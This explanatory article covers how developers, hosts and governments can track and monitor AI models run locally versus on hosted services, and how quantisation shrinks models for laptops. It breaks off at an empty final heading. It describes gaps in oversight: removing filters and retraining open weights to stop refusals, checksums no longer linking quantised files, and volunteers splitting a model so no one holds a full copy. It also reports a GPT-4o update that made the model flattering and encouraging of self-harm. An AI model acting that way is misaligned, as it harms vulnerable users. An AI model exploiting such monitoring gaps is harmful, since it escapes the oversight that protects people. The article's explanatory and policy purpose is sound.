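# Tracking and monitoring AI models that run on private and consumer computers

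## What it means to know where an AI model is running

Tracking and monitoring an AI model means finding out where copies of it are stored, which machines run them, who operates those machines and what people do with the results. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can find much of this in its own records. But many developers now publish their models for anyone to download, and someone who runs one on a laptop does not have to tell the developer or anyone else.

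### Weights, inference and release

The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude consist mostly of numbers called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the system can predict text and eventually write it. The weights fit in ordinary computer files, and together with suitable software they are enough to run the model. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The software loads the weights into a computer's memory, takes in a question or an instruction, and calculates a reply. It can do this without a connection to the company that trained the model.

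That company decides how much access outsiders get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of options. The most closed is to give outsiders no access. Developers can also offer the model through an app, or through an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests. The most open option is to post the weights for download, which makes it an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but most developers withhold the training data and code, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that the older term overstates how transparent the models are. Of these components, the weights are the one that matters for knowing who runs which model.

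Whether anyone may download a model is a separate question from whose machine runs it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) distinguishes local hosting, on the user's own hardware, from managed hosting, where another organisation supplies and runs the machines. Self-hosting, in its usage, covers both local hosting and renting cloud machines, so a self-hosted model is one that its user runs on a machine the user owns or rents. A hosted service is a model that a company runs on its servers and offers over the internet.

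An open-weight model can run on a local machine or through a hosted service. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of language models on particle-physics software, covered 42 deployments. Twelve ran on hosted services, and four of those used models with downloadable weights. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, appeared twice in the same version, once on a local machine and once through a hosted service. Only the hosted run sent the test questions to another company.

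### What a hosting company can see and do

Every request to a hosted service passes through the company's machines, usually under an account. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in its developer documentation that it logs API use by default to detect abuse. For up to 30 days, those logs may contain users' prompts, the model's responses and the results of automatic classifiers. OpenAI also collects account details, billing information and usage statistics, so it knows which accounts use the API and how much. A host can require users to prove their identity as well. Business Today (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had begun to require a government ID and a live selfie in a small number of suspicious cases.

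The host can also limit how many requests an account sends, or block the account. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. These figures indicate the scale at which a host can act, but they are a poor measure of how many people tried to do harm. They count accounts rather than people, and an account can be banned for breaking the company's rules on supported regions.

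A company that runs a model on its own servers also controls the model itself. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. DW reported that Anthropic blocked every customer to make sure it complied. Fable 5 returned about two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). The order was based on nationality, which a customer's account does not necessarily record. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that AI companies would have to consider whether they need internal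 nationality checks.

A host's knowledge also has gaps, some of them deliberate. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a promise to eligible business customers that the company keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request. The safety checks compatible with that promise at the time examined each exchange separately, so they could miss a danger that emerges only over several exchanges. OpenAI was previewing a new system to fix this. Other gaps exist because a host doesn't see what happens outside its service. For example, it may read a request for a sales letter and never learn who received the letter.

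A developer loses most of these powers when it releases a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists gating access, monitoring use and rolling back a release as controls that developers of closed models take for granted and developers of open-weight models lose. When OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models, it warned that it could not add safeguards or revoke access if attackers altered them. OpenAI does not offer these models through its API, so its API logs don't show how people use them. Yet Casper and colleagues report that the larger model had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, a website that stores and distributes model files.

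A developer can still ask such websites to take the files down. This hinders casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

If another company hosts the released weights, that company, instead of the developer, holds the account records and prompts and can suspend accounts. These records are hidden from everyone but the user only when the user runs the model on a private machine.

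| | Developer hosts the model | Another company hosts released weights | User runs released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds account records? | The developer | The hosting company | Nobody, or a cloud provider if the user rents the machine |
| Who can read prompts and replies? | The developer, within its promises to customers | The hosting company, within its own promises | The user |
| Who can count requests? | The developer | The hosting company | The user |
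| Who can cut a user off? | The developer | The hosting company, from its own service | Nobody, though a cloud provider can close a rented machine |
| Who can withdraw the model? | The developer | The hosting company, from its own service | The user |

### What users gain, and what others lose

People have good reasons to run models on their own computers. A doctor who runs a model on a computer in the surgery can summarise patients' notes without sending them to another firm. Solaiman and colleagues add that local users can keep the same version of a model as long as they like, don't depend on an outside provider, and can adapt the model without restriction. Tse and colleagues note that local models also work where the internet is unreliable. Some research into what happens inside a model needs direct access to the weights, which an API does not give. In June 2026, customers lost access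 to Fable 5 because of a government order to its provider, but such an order could not have switched off a model stored on their own disks. Local use also no longer takes much skill. Hunt (2026), in *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, describes getting a free model to work on a Windows laptop in about five minutes.

Private use also carries real risks, because a user who holds the weights can switch off any filter that came with them and retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A company that hosts a model might notice such requests and close the user's account, but there is no account to close when the model runs on a private machine, and outsiders may learn of the activity only after it has caused harm.

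### Four questions

People who ask where a model is running usually want to know four things: which model it is, where it runs, who runs it, and what it is used for.

"What", "where" and "who" are each less simple than they sound. Users rename model files and retrain models, so Casper and colleagues ask both "What model is this?" and how it has been changed since its release. "Where" can mean a country, an internet address or one particular computer. "Who" can mean the machine's owner or the person typing, who may not know each other.

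Answering one question often leaves the rest open. If police find the weights of a well-known open model on a suspect's laptop, they know which model it is, where it is and whose machine holds it, but not whether anyone ever ran it or for what purpose. If a bank's customers receive a thousand fraudulent emails whose wording plainly came from a language model, the bank knows what the model was used for, but not which model it was, what machine it ran on or who operated it.

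The police found a copy, meaning a stored set of weights. A running instance is a process that has loaded a copy into memory, and a use is what somebody asks that process to do. A copy can sit untouched for years, while a single running instance can serve thousands of people. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, lists the available models separately from those now running, according to *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on such machines. Ollama can also pass requests to a model in the cloud, so a working chat window on a laptop does not prove that the laptop is doing the inference.

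Tracking means locating copies and running instances of a model, while monitoring means observing how people use them. When a customer has Zero Data Retention, OpenAI knows that the model is running on servers under its control but keeps no record of the prompts, so it can track the model but do little monitoring. The bank with the fraudulent emails, by contrast, has evidence of how a model was used but knows little about where it is running.

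Different groups want to know different things about running models. A developer may want to know how widely its model is used, whether users follow the licence, and which of them still run a version with a known flaw. A company's security team mostly wants to know which machines on its own network run a model, and whether any of them responds to requests from strangers.

Governments tend to start from a harm and trace it back to the model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act as they grew more capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes tools for tracing harmful models back to their origin. The UK AI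 Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* has a similar aim and says that the available techniques, like fingerprinting in criminal investigations, are useful even though a person can evade them with some effort.

Researchers can often work with less information. *The ATOM Report* (2026) measures the adoption of open language models, which requires only totals, not names. This matters to the dispute over privacy because a count of running models is far less intrusive than a record of who asked what.

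### Five test cases

The following cases are invented. They differ in who knows what, and a method that works well for one may be useless for another.

A phone manufacturer builds a small model into its phones to suggest replies to messages. Each phone sends telemetry, which is usage data that software reports to its maker. The telemetry includes the model's version, a device number and a daily count of requests, but none of the text people write with the model's help, which stays on the phone. The manufacturer therefore knows which model runs on which devices and how often, and it can link most devices to a customer's account.

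Suppose a small firm rents a server from a cloud provider and loads an open-weight model onto it to answer customers' questions. The provider has the firm's name and payment details, knows which data centre the server is in, and can measure the load on its chips. It does not know which model the firm has loaded, or even that the server is running inference, unless it looks further. The model's developer has no information about where the firm is running the model or that the firm is using it.

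A student receives a model from a friend on a memory stick and runs it on a laptop with no network connection. Somebody has quantised the model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary laptop. A website may have counted the download that the friend's copy came from, but no record connects that download to the student, and only the student can answer all four questions.

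An open home server is a hobbyist's computer that runs a model and, because of a wrong setting, answers requests from anyone on the internet. A stranger who finds it can learn its address and the names of its models, and can use the models, but the hobbyist's name does not appear. The hobbyist has never met these users and may not know they exist.

Some open-weight models are too large for any home computer. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the graphics chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, cost at least $200,000. But a network of twenty volunteers in several countries could run a model of that size by dividing it among their machines. Each machine would hold a slice of the weights, do its share of the calculation and pass the intermediate numbers to the next, while a coordinating program kept a list of the volunteers' addresses. Most volunteers would never handle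 the question or the finished reply. None would have a complete copy, so an inspector who searched one home would find only a twentieth of the model, even though the whole model was running.

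## How quantisation makes a model small enough for a laptop

Developers usually publish a model's weights as 16-bit numbers, and in that form even a fairly small model can fill a typical laptop's memory. Quantisation replaces these with coarser numbers that need fewer bits, and anyone who has the weights can do it without asking the developer. How far the weights can be shrunk this way largely determines which models people can run privately and which still need a server.

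### How much memory a model needs

Model names often include the number of parameters, which for this purpose means the number of weights. Since a byte holds eight bits, the size of the weights is:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has about 8.03 billion parameters, which take up 16.1 GB at 16 bits each. Q4_K_M, a common quantisation setting for home use, averages 4.89 bits per parameter on this model, reducing it to 4.9 GB. Both results match the file sizes in the *quantize* documentation for llama.cpp, a free program that runs models on ordinary processors and graphics chips. The program loads the whole model into memory, so a model needs about as much memory as disk space.

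A running model also needs room for the conversation. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token so far, each layer of the model keeps two lists of numbers, called keys and values, to avoid recalculating them whenever it produces another token. This key-value cache grows with the length of the conversation:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

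The 2 stands for keys and values, and the heads are parallel units within a layer that use information from earlier text. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At 2 bytes per number, each token adds 131,072 bytes, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 English words) needs 1.05 GB. Adding the 4.9 GB of weights brings the total to about 6 GB, which fits comfortably on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

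The cache needs more memory for longer documents. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, it would need 17.2 GB, more than the unquantised weights, so some programs quantise the cache too.

### Rounding four weights by hand

The simplest method of quantisation is rounding to the nearest step. The software picks a step size, called the scale, divides each weight by it and rounds the result to a whole number. It stores the whole numbers and the scale, and multiplies each whole number by the scale when the model runs.

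Four bits can represent sixteen values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. If a model's weights are 0.12, −0.35, 0.07 and 0.28, the largest, ignoring the sign, is 0.35, and dividing that by 7 gives a scale of 0.05.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.05 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.35 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
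| 0.28 | 5.6 | 6 | 0.30 | +0.02 |

Each error here is at most half the scale, or 0.025. One more bit would roughly halve the scale, and *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) shows that this cuts the expected squared error to about a quarter.

A weight that is much larger than the rest makes the others less accurate. If the second weight were −3.5 instead of −0.35, the scale would have to be 0.5, and the other three weights would be rounded to 0, 0 and 0.5. Quantisation programs therefore split the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale, so that an unusually large weight reduces accuracy only in its own block.

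The extra scales take up space. In Q4_0, an older llama.cpp format, 32 weights share one 16-bit scale. The weights need 32 × 4 = 128 bits and the scale adds 16, for a total of 144 bits. Modular's *Q4_0Encoding* gives the same figure as 18 bytes per block. That is 4.5 bits per weight, so a "4-bit" file is about an eighth larger than it would be at exactly 4 bits per weight. Blocks of 16 would fit the weights more closely but use 5 bits per weight.

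### Better ways to round

Plain rounding doesn't account for how its errors affect the model's output. Two widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ, first run sample text through the model and use the resulting measurements to guide the rounding.

Elias Frantar and colleagues introduced the quantisation method GPTQ in 2022. It works through the model layer by layer, recording which of a layer's inputs tend to rise and fall together on sample text. It then rounds the layer's weights in order, and after each step adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for the rounding error.

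Suppose two of the four weights above, 0.12 and 0.07, multiply inputs that both equal 1, so the correct output is 0.19. Rounding them separately gives 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, which is 0.04 too low. GPTQ would round the first weight to 0.10 and add the missing 0.02 to the second, making it 0.09, which rounds to 0.10. The output is then 0.20, which is 0.01 too high. The second weight ends up further from its original value than under plain rounding, but the layer's output is closer to correct. In a real layer the inputs are only partly related, so later weights can make up for only some of the error.

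An error in a weight does more harm when the weight multiplies a large input. AWQ, which Ji Lin and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore uses the sample text to find inputs that are typically large. Before rounding, it multiplies the weights for those inputs by a factor, and it divides the inputs by the same factor when the model runs. This shrinks the rounding error without otherwise changing the product.

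Suppose 0.07 is one of the weights to protect. Doubling it gives 0.14, which rounds to 0.15. Halving the input has the same effect as halving the rounded weight to 0.075, so the error falls from 0.02 to 0.005. The largest weight in the block is still 0.35, so the scale and the rounding of the other weights do not change. But if AWQ doubled −0.35 instead, the scale would double too, and the other weights would be rounded more coarsely. AWQ therefore tries several factors and keeps the one that best preserves the layer's output.

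The k-quants of llama.cpp save space on the scales and use some of it for the weights that matter most. A k-quant groups 256 weights into a super-block. In the 4-bit type, Q4_K, each super-block contains eight blocks of 32 weights, as *Explanation of the new k-quant methods* describes. Every block has a minimum as well as a scale, so its sixteen steps can cover the range of its weights even if that range is not centred on zero. Storing both at 16 bits would bring the total to 5 bits per weight. Q4_K instead stores them at 6 bits each and adds two 16-bit numbers per super-block to restore them. The weights take 1,024 bits, the eight scales and eight minimums take 96, and the two shared numbers take 32. The total is 1,152 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight, the same as Q4_0, which has no minimums.

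Q4_K_M, the setting that shrank Llama 3.1 8B to 4.9 GB, stores most of the model in Q4_K but uses a 6-bit type for some of the more sensitive parts, so it averages 4.89 bits per weight rather than 4.5. A good mixture of types greatly reduces the error for slightly more bits per weight, according to the *llama.cpp* guide for Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. llama.cpp can also use sample text to estimate which weights matter most, and its documentation highly recommends doing so.

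The output is a GGUF file, which holds the weights and the information a program needs to run them. Hugging Face's documentation lists Ollama, LM Studio and GPT4All among the programs that work with these files. Quantising a converted model takes one command, and a web page can do it for people who don't want to install anything. The new file has different bytes from the original, so comparing checksums no longer links the two.

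### Training a model for low precision

GPTQ, AWQ and k-quants all start from a finished model. Quantisation-aware training instead simulates the rounding while the model is still learning, as *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) explains. At each step, the software calculates the model's errors using rounded weights, then corrects a more precise copy of those weights. A tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on its rounded value, so the software ignores the rounding when it works out which way to correct each weight. After many steps, the model has weights that still work well once rounded.

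Quantisation-aware training needs training data and far more computing power than converting a file, so most people convert the file instead. The benefit of the training is greatest at very low precision. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) compared both approaches on Qwen3-4B at 2 bits. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the version converted with GPTQ scored 4.80% and the version given quantisation-aware training scored 78.27%. On the harder AIME problems, from a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, the trained version scored only 22.78%.

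OpenAI took a similar approach with its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. It quantised most of their weights during the later stages of training and published them in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Each block of 32 weights in this format shares an 8-bit scale, so a weight takes up 4.25 bits on average. The stored values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. They are closer together near zero, where most weights are. The smaller gpt-oss model has 21 billion parameters and takes up less than 14 GB, so a machine with 16 GB of memory can run it with little to spare. Users don't need to quantise the official release because it is already small, and OpenAI did not publish a 16-bit original.

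### Why smaller files also run faster

A language model produces its reply one token at a time. For each token, the processor has to fetch nearly all the weights from memory, and on a personal computer fetching them usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, therefore sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

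If a laptop's memory delivers 100 GB a second, Llama 3.1 8B can produce at most about 6 tokens a second at 16 bits and about 20 at Q4_K_M, ignoring the cache. Measured speeds rise as the formula predicts only up to a point. The table uses llama.cpp's own measurements for this model on one machine. The last column multiplies size by speed to estimate how much data the machine read each second.

| Format | Bits per weight | Size | Tokens per second | Data read per second |
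|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (unquantised) | 16.00 | 16.1 GB | 29.2 | 469 GB |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 8.5 GB | 50.9 | 435 GB |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.9 GB | 71.9 | 354 GB |
| IQ1_S | 2.00 | 2.0 GB | 79.7 | 160 GB |

Going from 16 bits to Q4_K_M made the file 3.3 times smaller and the output 2.5 times faster. Going further to IQ1_S, which is less than half the size of Q4_K_M, made the output only 11% faster. The processor has to unpack the compressed weights before using them, and at very low precision that work seems to take up most of the time saved. On the two server processors that Kurt tested, the 5-bit Q5_0 format produced 6.7 tokens a second and the smaller Q4_K_M only 5.1, so the design of a format can affect speed more than its size does.

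Quantisation does little to improve how fast a model reads a prompt. The processor can apply each weight it fetches to hundreds of prompt tokens, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. In llama.cpp's measurements, the unquantised model read prompts at 923 tokens a second and the quantised Q4_K_M version at 822.

Long conversations slow the output because the processor reads the cache as well as the weights for every token. Kim (2026), in *NariQ*, measured this with a 2.5-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model. This version produced 99 tokens a second after about 4,000 tokens of text and 77 after about 64,000.

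A quantised model may also need more tokens to reach an answer. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, and Lian and colleagues found that quantisation often lengthens it. Across six tests, Qwen3-4B's reasoning grew by an average of 42.5% with plain 4-bit rounding and 8.2% with AWQ. The extra tokens can cancel out the gain in speed. The same model took 285 seconds to complete one set of reasoning problems at 16 bits and 292 seconds at 4 bits, even though the 4-bit software typically generates tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

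#### Mixture-of-experts models

Llama 3.1 8B is a dense model, which uses practically all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has groups of weights called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that this model, from the French company Mistral, uses only 49 billion of its one trillion parameters for each token. At 4.5 bits per weight, the machine reads about 28 GB per token, compared with 563 GB for a dense model of the same size, so in principle Large 4 runs twenty times as fast.

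The router chooses experts again for every token, however, so the computer may need any expert next and has to keep all 563 GB available. Memory is the fastest place to keep them. A solid-state drive that delivers 5 GB a second would take more than five seconds to supply the weights for one token if none of them were already in memory.

This design has let models' total size grow faster than the computation needed per token. Mistral's previous large model had 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, according to heise online's *Mistral 3*. Its successor has nearly half again as many parameters in total, but only a fifth more active ones. Quantisation has to offset the growth in total size for such a model to fit on a private machine.

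### How much quality a model loses

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) points out that people almost never run small open-weight models at full precision, so results for the original weights may not describe the copies people use. How much the copies differ from the originals depends on the number of bits, the model's size, the quantisation method and the task.

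Kurt (2026) ran 13 quantised versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct through five tests, which covered school mathematics, common sense, instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, tested 76 combinations of model, method and bit width. They calculated how much of its original performance each model kept, after subtracting what it would score by guessing. The Qwen3 figures below are for GPTQ.

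| Nominal bits | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, average score | Qwen3-0.6B, performance kept | Qwen3-4B, performance kept | Qwen3-14B, performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 69.47 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 69.41 | 100.7% | 100.1% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 69.15 | 70.8% | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 65.49 | 30.6% | 72.4% | 87.9% |
| 2 | not tested | 6.3% | 2.5% | 8.4% |

The Llama results are for Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q3_K_S. Small differences between their scores mean little. One 5-bit version scored 69.92, higher than the original model, but Kurt warns that such gains may be noise.

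#### Eight bits

The losses at 8 bits are usually too small to notice. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found the same for five models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, even with long inputs. But *OWL* (2025), which tests how well models recall literary texts across languages, found that 8-bit quantisation lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by up to 25 percentage points on passages in translations it was unlikely to have seen. The 8B version was largely unaffected, although larger models usually lose less from quantisation.

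#### Four bits

Quantising to 4 bits harms small models much more than large ones. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B kept 98.1% of its performance, but the smallest Qwen3 model lost nearly a third. To explain the difference, they traced the rounding errors through the network. In larger models, each layer introduces smaller errors relative to the signal, and later layers amplify them less.

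Quantisation can cause damage that shows up on hard tasks but not on easy ones. Lian and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. Its score fell from 76.7% at 16 bits to 50.0% with plain 4-bit rounding, a loss of eight problems, even though the plainly rounded version did slightly better than the original on three general tests. With GPTQ and AWQ, which round more carefully, the model scored 73.3% and 80.0% on the AIME, each one problem away from the original score. These methods prevented most of the damage in this case, but 30 problems are too few to rank them.

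Studies differ on which 4-bit methods are reliable. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that AWQ often kept losses within 2.5% or 5%, while several other methods, including GPTQ, lost substantial accuracy on most tasks. GPTQ did well in Zhou and colleagues' tests, so the software that applies a method and the choice of tasks probably matter too. In *A Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs* (2026), both methods generally kept performance within 4.5% of the original model's. Reasoning collapsed when the study also reduced activations, the numbers that pass between layers, to 4 bits. llama.cpp generally keeps activations at higher precision, so its users mostly avoid this problem.

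*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* found that performance losses at 4 bits tended to grow with the length of the input, and were significant when the input was not in English. Someone using a 4-bit model to summarise a long contract in Polish may therefore get worse results than they would expect from the published English scores.

A quantised model can also behave differently while scoring the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested four coding agents, which are models that write programs, run them and use the results to try again. Quantising them to 4 bits made the files about 3.4 times smaller and caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. But one of them, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, went from solving problems at the first attempt to solving them over repeated attempts.

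#### Three bits and below

At 3 bits, performance depends heavily on the quantisation method. Zhou and colleagues measured the additional loss in performance when models of roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters went from 4 bits to 3. The median loss was 43.7 percentage points for plain rounding, 12.7 for GPTQ, 10.8 for AWQ and 5.9 for SpQR, which keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision. Knowledge and reasoning suffered more than common sense. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that 3-bit AWQ cut one model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.6% to 47.0% and made its reasoning 4.5 times as long.

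Labels such as "3-bit" are a poor guide to a quantised model's size and performance. Q3_K_S, the weakest of Kurt's "3-bit" versions, uses 3.64 bits per weight on Llama 3.1 8B, counting the scales and the parts stored at higher precision. It lost about four points on average but more than nine on school mathematics.

Until recently, files at or below 3 bits also did badly on long agent tasks with many tool calls. Kim compared published versions of Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software engineering tasks that take an agent about 150 tool calls each. Versions at or below 3 bits solved at most 72% as many tasks as the 16-bit original. Kim's method, NariQ, quantises the model using records of the original working as an agent. It measures errors only on the tokens the model wrote, because much of an agent session is file contents and program output that the model only has to read.

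The NariQ version solved 47 tasks at 3.0 bits and 46 at 2.5 bits, against 44 for the original, but these differences are within the margin of error. At 2.0 bits it solved 33. The 2.5-bit file takes up 8.4 GB, compared with 55.6 GB for the full 16-bit release, so a model that used to need expensive hardware now fits on a gaming PC. The evidence covers a single model, and the scores of the competing files came from a different test set-up. Still, it shows that the poor results of earlier 3-bit files were partly due to the methods used, and that better methods can let the same machines run larger models.

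Quantising a model to 2 bits with standard methods usually ruins it. Prejzner tested three models at six levels of precision on 67 tasks that required software tools, most of them in Polish. When precision dropped from 3 bits to 2, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, went from 48 completed tasks to 3, and the other two went from 31 to 10 and from 15 to 1. Larger size does little to prevent this, since even Qwen3-14B kept only 8.4% of its performance at 2 bits in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

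### Models that still do not fit

The largest open-weight models are too big for a laptop's memory even after quantisation. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 249 GB at Q4_K_M, according to llama.cpp, and most laptops have 16 or 32 GB of memory.

Mistral Large 4 is larger still, with one trillion parameters according to Mistral. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the weights were available on Hugging Face. *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can* (Bartlett, 2026) gives the size of the smallest quantised version as 233 GB and links to files from Unsloth, a company that publishes quantised models. That size is plausible under the formula, because 233 GB spread over a trillion weights is 1.86 bits each, close to the 2.00 bits of llama.cpp's smallest setting for Llama 3.1 8B. Bartlett considers the model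 suited to servers and too large for a PC with a high-end gaming card and 64 GB of memory.

Even at one bit per weight, a trillion parameters would need 125 GB, not counting the cache. Someone who wants to run Mistral Large 4 privately must therefore buy a server, rent one, or pool machines as the twenty volunteers did.

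## How capable models on consumer machines are

By mid-2026, a good laptop or gaming graphics card could run models that scored about as well on a widely used index as leading hosted models released five to eight months earlier. These small models know fewer facts, reply more slowly and fall further behind on harder tasks.

### Scores in 2026

The eight-month figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). The company's Intelligence Index combines results from tests of knowledge, reasoning and practical work. In April, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, the same as GPT-5 at low effort. Both small models can run on a MacBook after quantisation. OpenAI had released GPT-5 just under eight months before Google released Gemma 4. More effort usually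 raises a model's score, though, so the small models had probably not caught up with GPT-5 at higher effort.

By August the gap seemed smaller. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Simon Willison (2026) noted that this newer model matched GPT-5.6 Luna, a hosted OpenAI model, and was one point behind GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) had found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.4, released in March. Together, these comparisons put Qwen3.8 27B a little over five months behind the closed models. The estimate is rough, partly because the index may have changed between June and August.

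Models with the same total score can have different strengths. In the April comparison, Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 (medium effort) by 55 to 46 on agent tasks, but scored −42 to GPT-5's −10 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored −30. Artificial Analysis concludes that more parameters improve recall and that small models cannot close the gap by reasoning for longer. A user can partly compensate by connecting the model to a search engine, but the searches then pass through somebody else's server.

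Harder tests also widen the gaps between models' scores. On version 5.0.2 of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model 20 points instead of 52. Scores from different versions are not comparable, and large models also lost points when the tests changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.7 trillion parameters, fell from 53 points in August to 36 on the version that Artificial Analysis introduced in September. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fell from 60 in June to 50 in September. The gap between these two models grew from about 7 points to 14, although neither model had changed. Tests that have become too easy will therefore make a lag look shorter than it is.

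Ellis, in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, warns against treating models with similar scores as nearly equal. Qwen3.6 27B scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%. Qwen therefore failed twice as often, though some people concluded from the scores that local models were only 12% behind. If a job required solving ten such problems in a row, and success on each was independent of the others, Qwen would finish about 8% of jobs and Opus 30%.

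### Epoch AI's comparison for one gaming card

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated more systematically how long models that fit on a single gaming card take to match the best performance of any model. A model counted as fitting if the card's own memory could hold all the model's weights at 4 bits, a key-value cache for 8,000 tokens and about 2 GiB of overhead. This limited models to 28 billion parameters on Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, and 40 billion on the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. The group fitted one trend line to the best scores of models within the limit and another to the best scores of any model, then calculated the average time between the lines.

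| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Several abilities, combined in one score | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI summarised this as a lag of 6 to 12 months. The measures overlap, because the index then included both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI warned that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits that warning, because LM Arena has no fixed set of correct answers that developers could train a model towards. But small models were also catching up there, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for the leading models.

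The size limits depend on how people use the card. Users can run larger models by moving some of the weights to the computer's main memory or quantising below 4 bits, though this reduces speed or quality. Reasoning models lower the limit because they may write 20,000 tokens for one answer. Epoch AI estimates that the cache for an answer that long would take up 15 GiB. By the same arithmetic, an RTX 5090 would have room for only about 25 billion parameters.

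### Open models of any size

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day since the start of January, it took the strongest open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher than the leading model, the lag grew to six months. Even six months may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their strongest models.

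The four-month figure measures how soon a capability becomes available to anyone who can download the weights and find enough hardware, including a company with many servers. The 6-to-12-month figure measures how soon it runs on one card, which cost under $2,500 in 2025. Subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake because they come from different years and use different measures. But the strongest open models, like Mistral Large 4, are far too large for a gaming card, so for some time after their release most people can use them only on someone else's machines.

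### How many everyday questions a local model can answer

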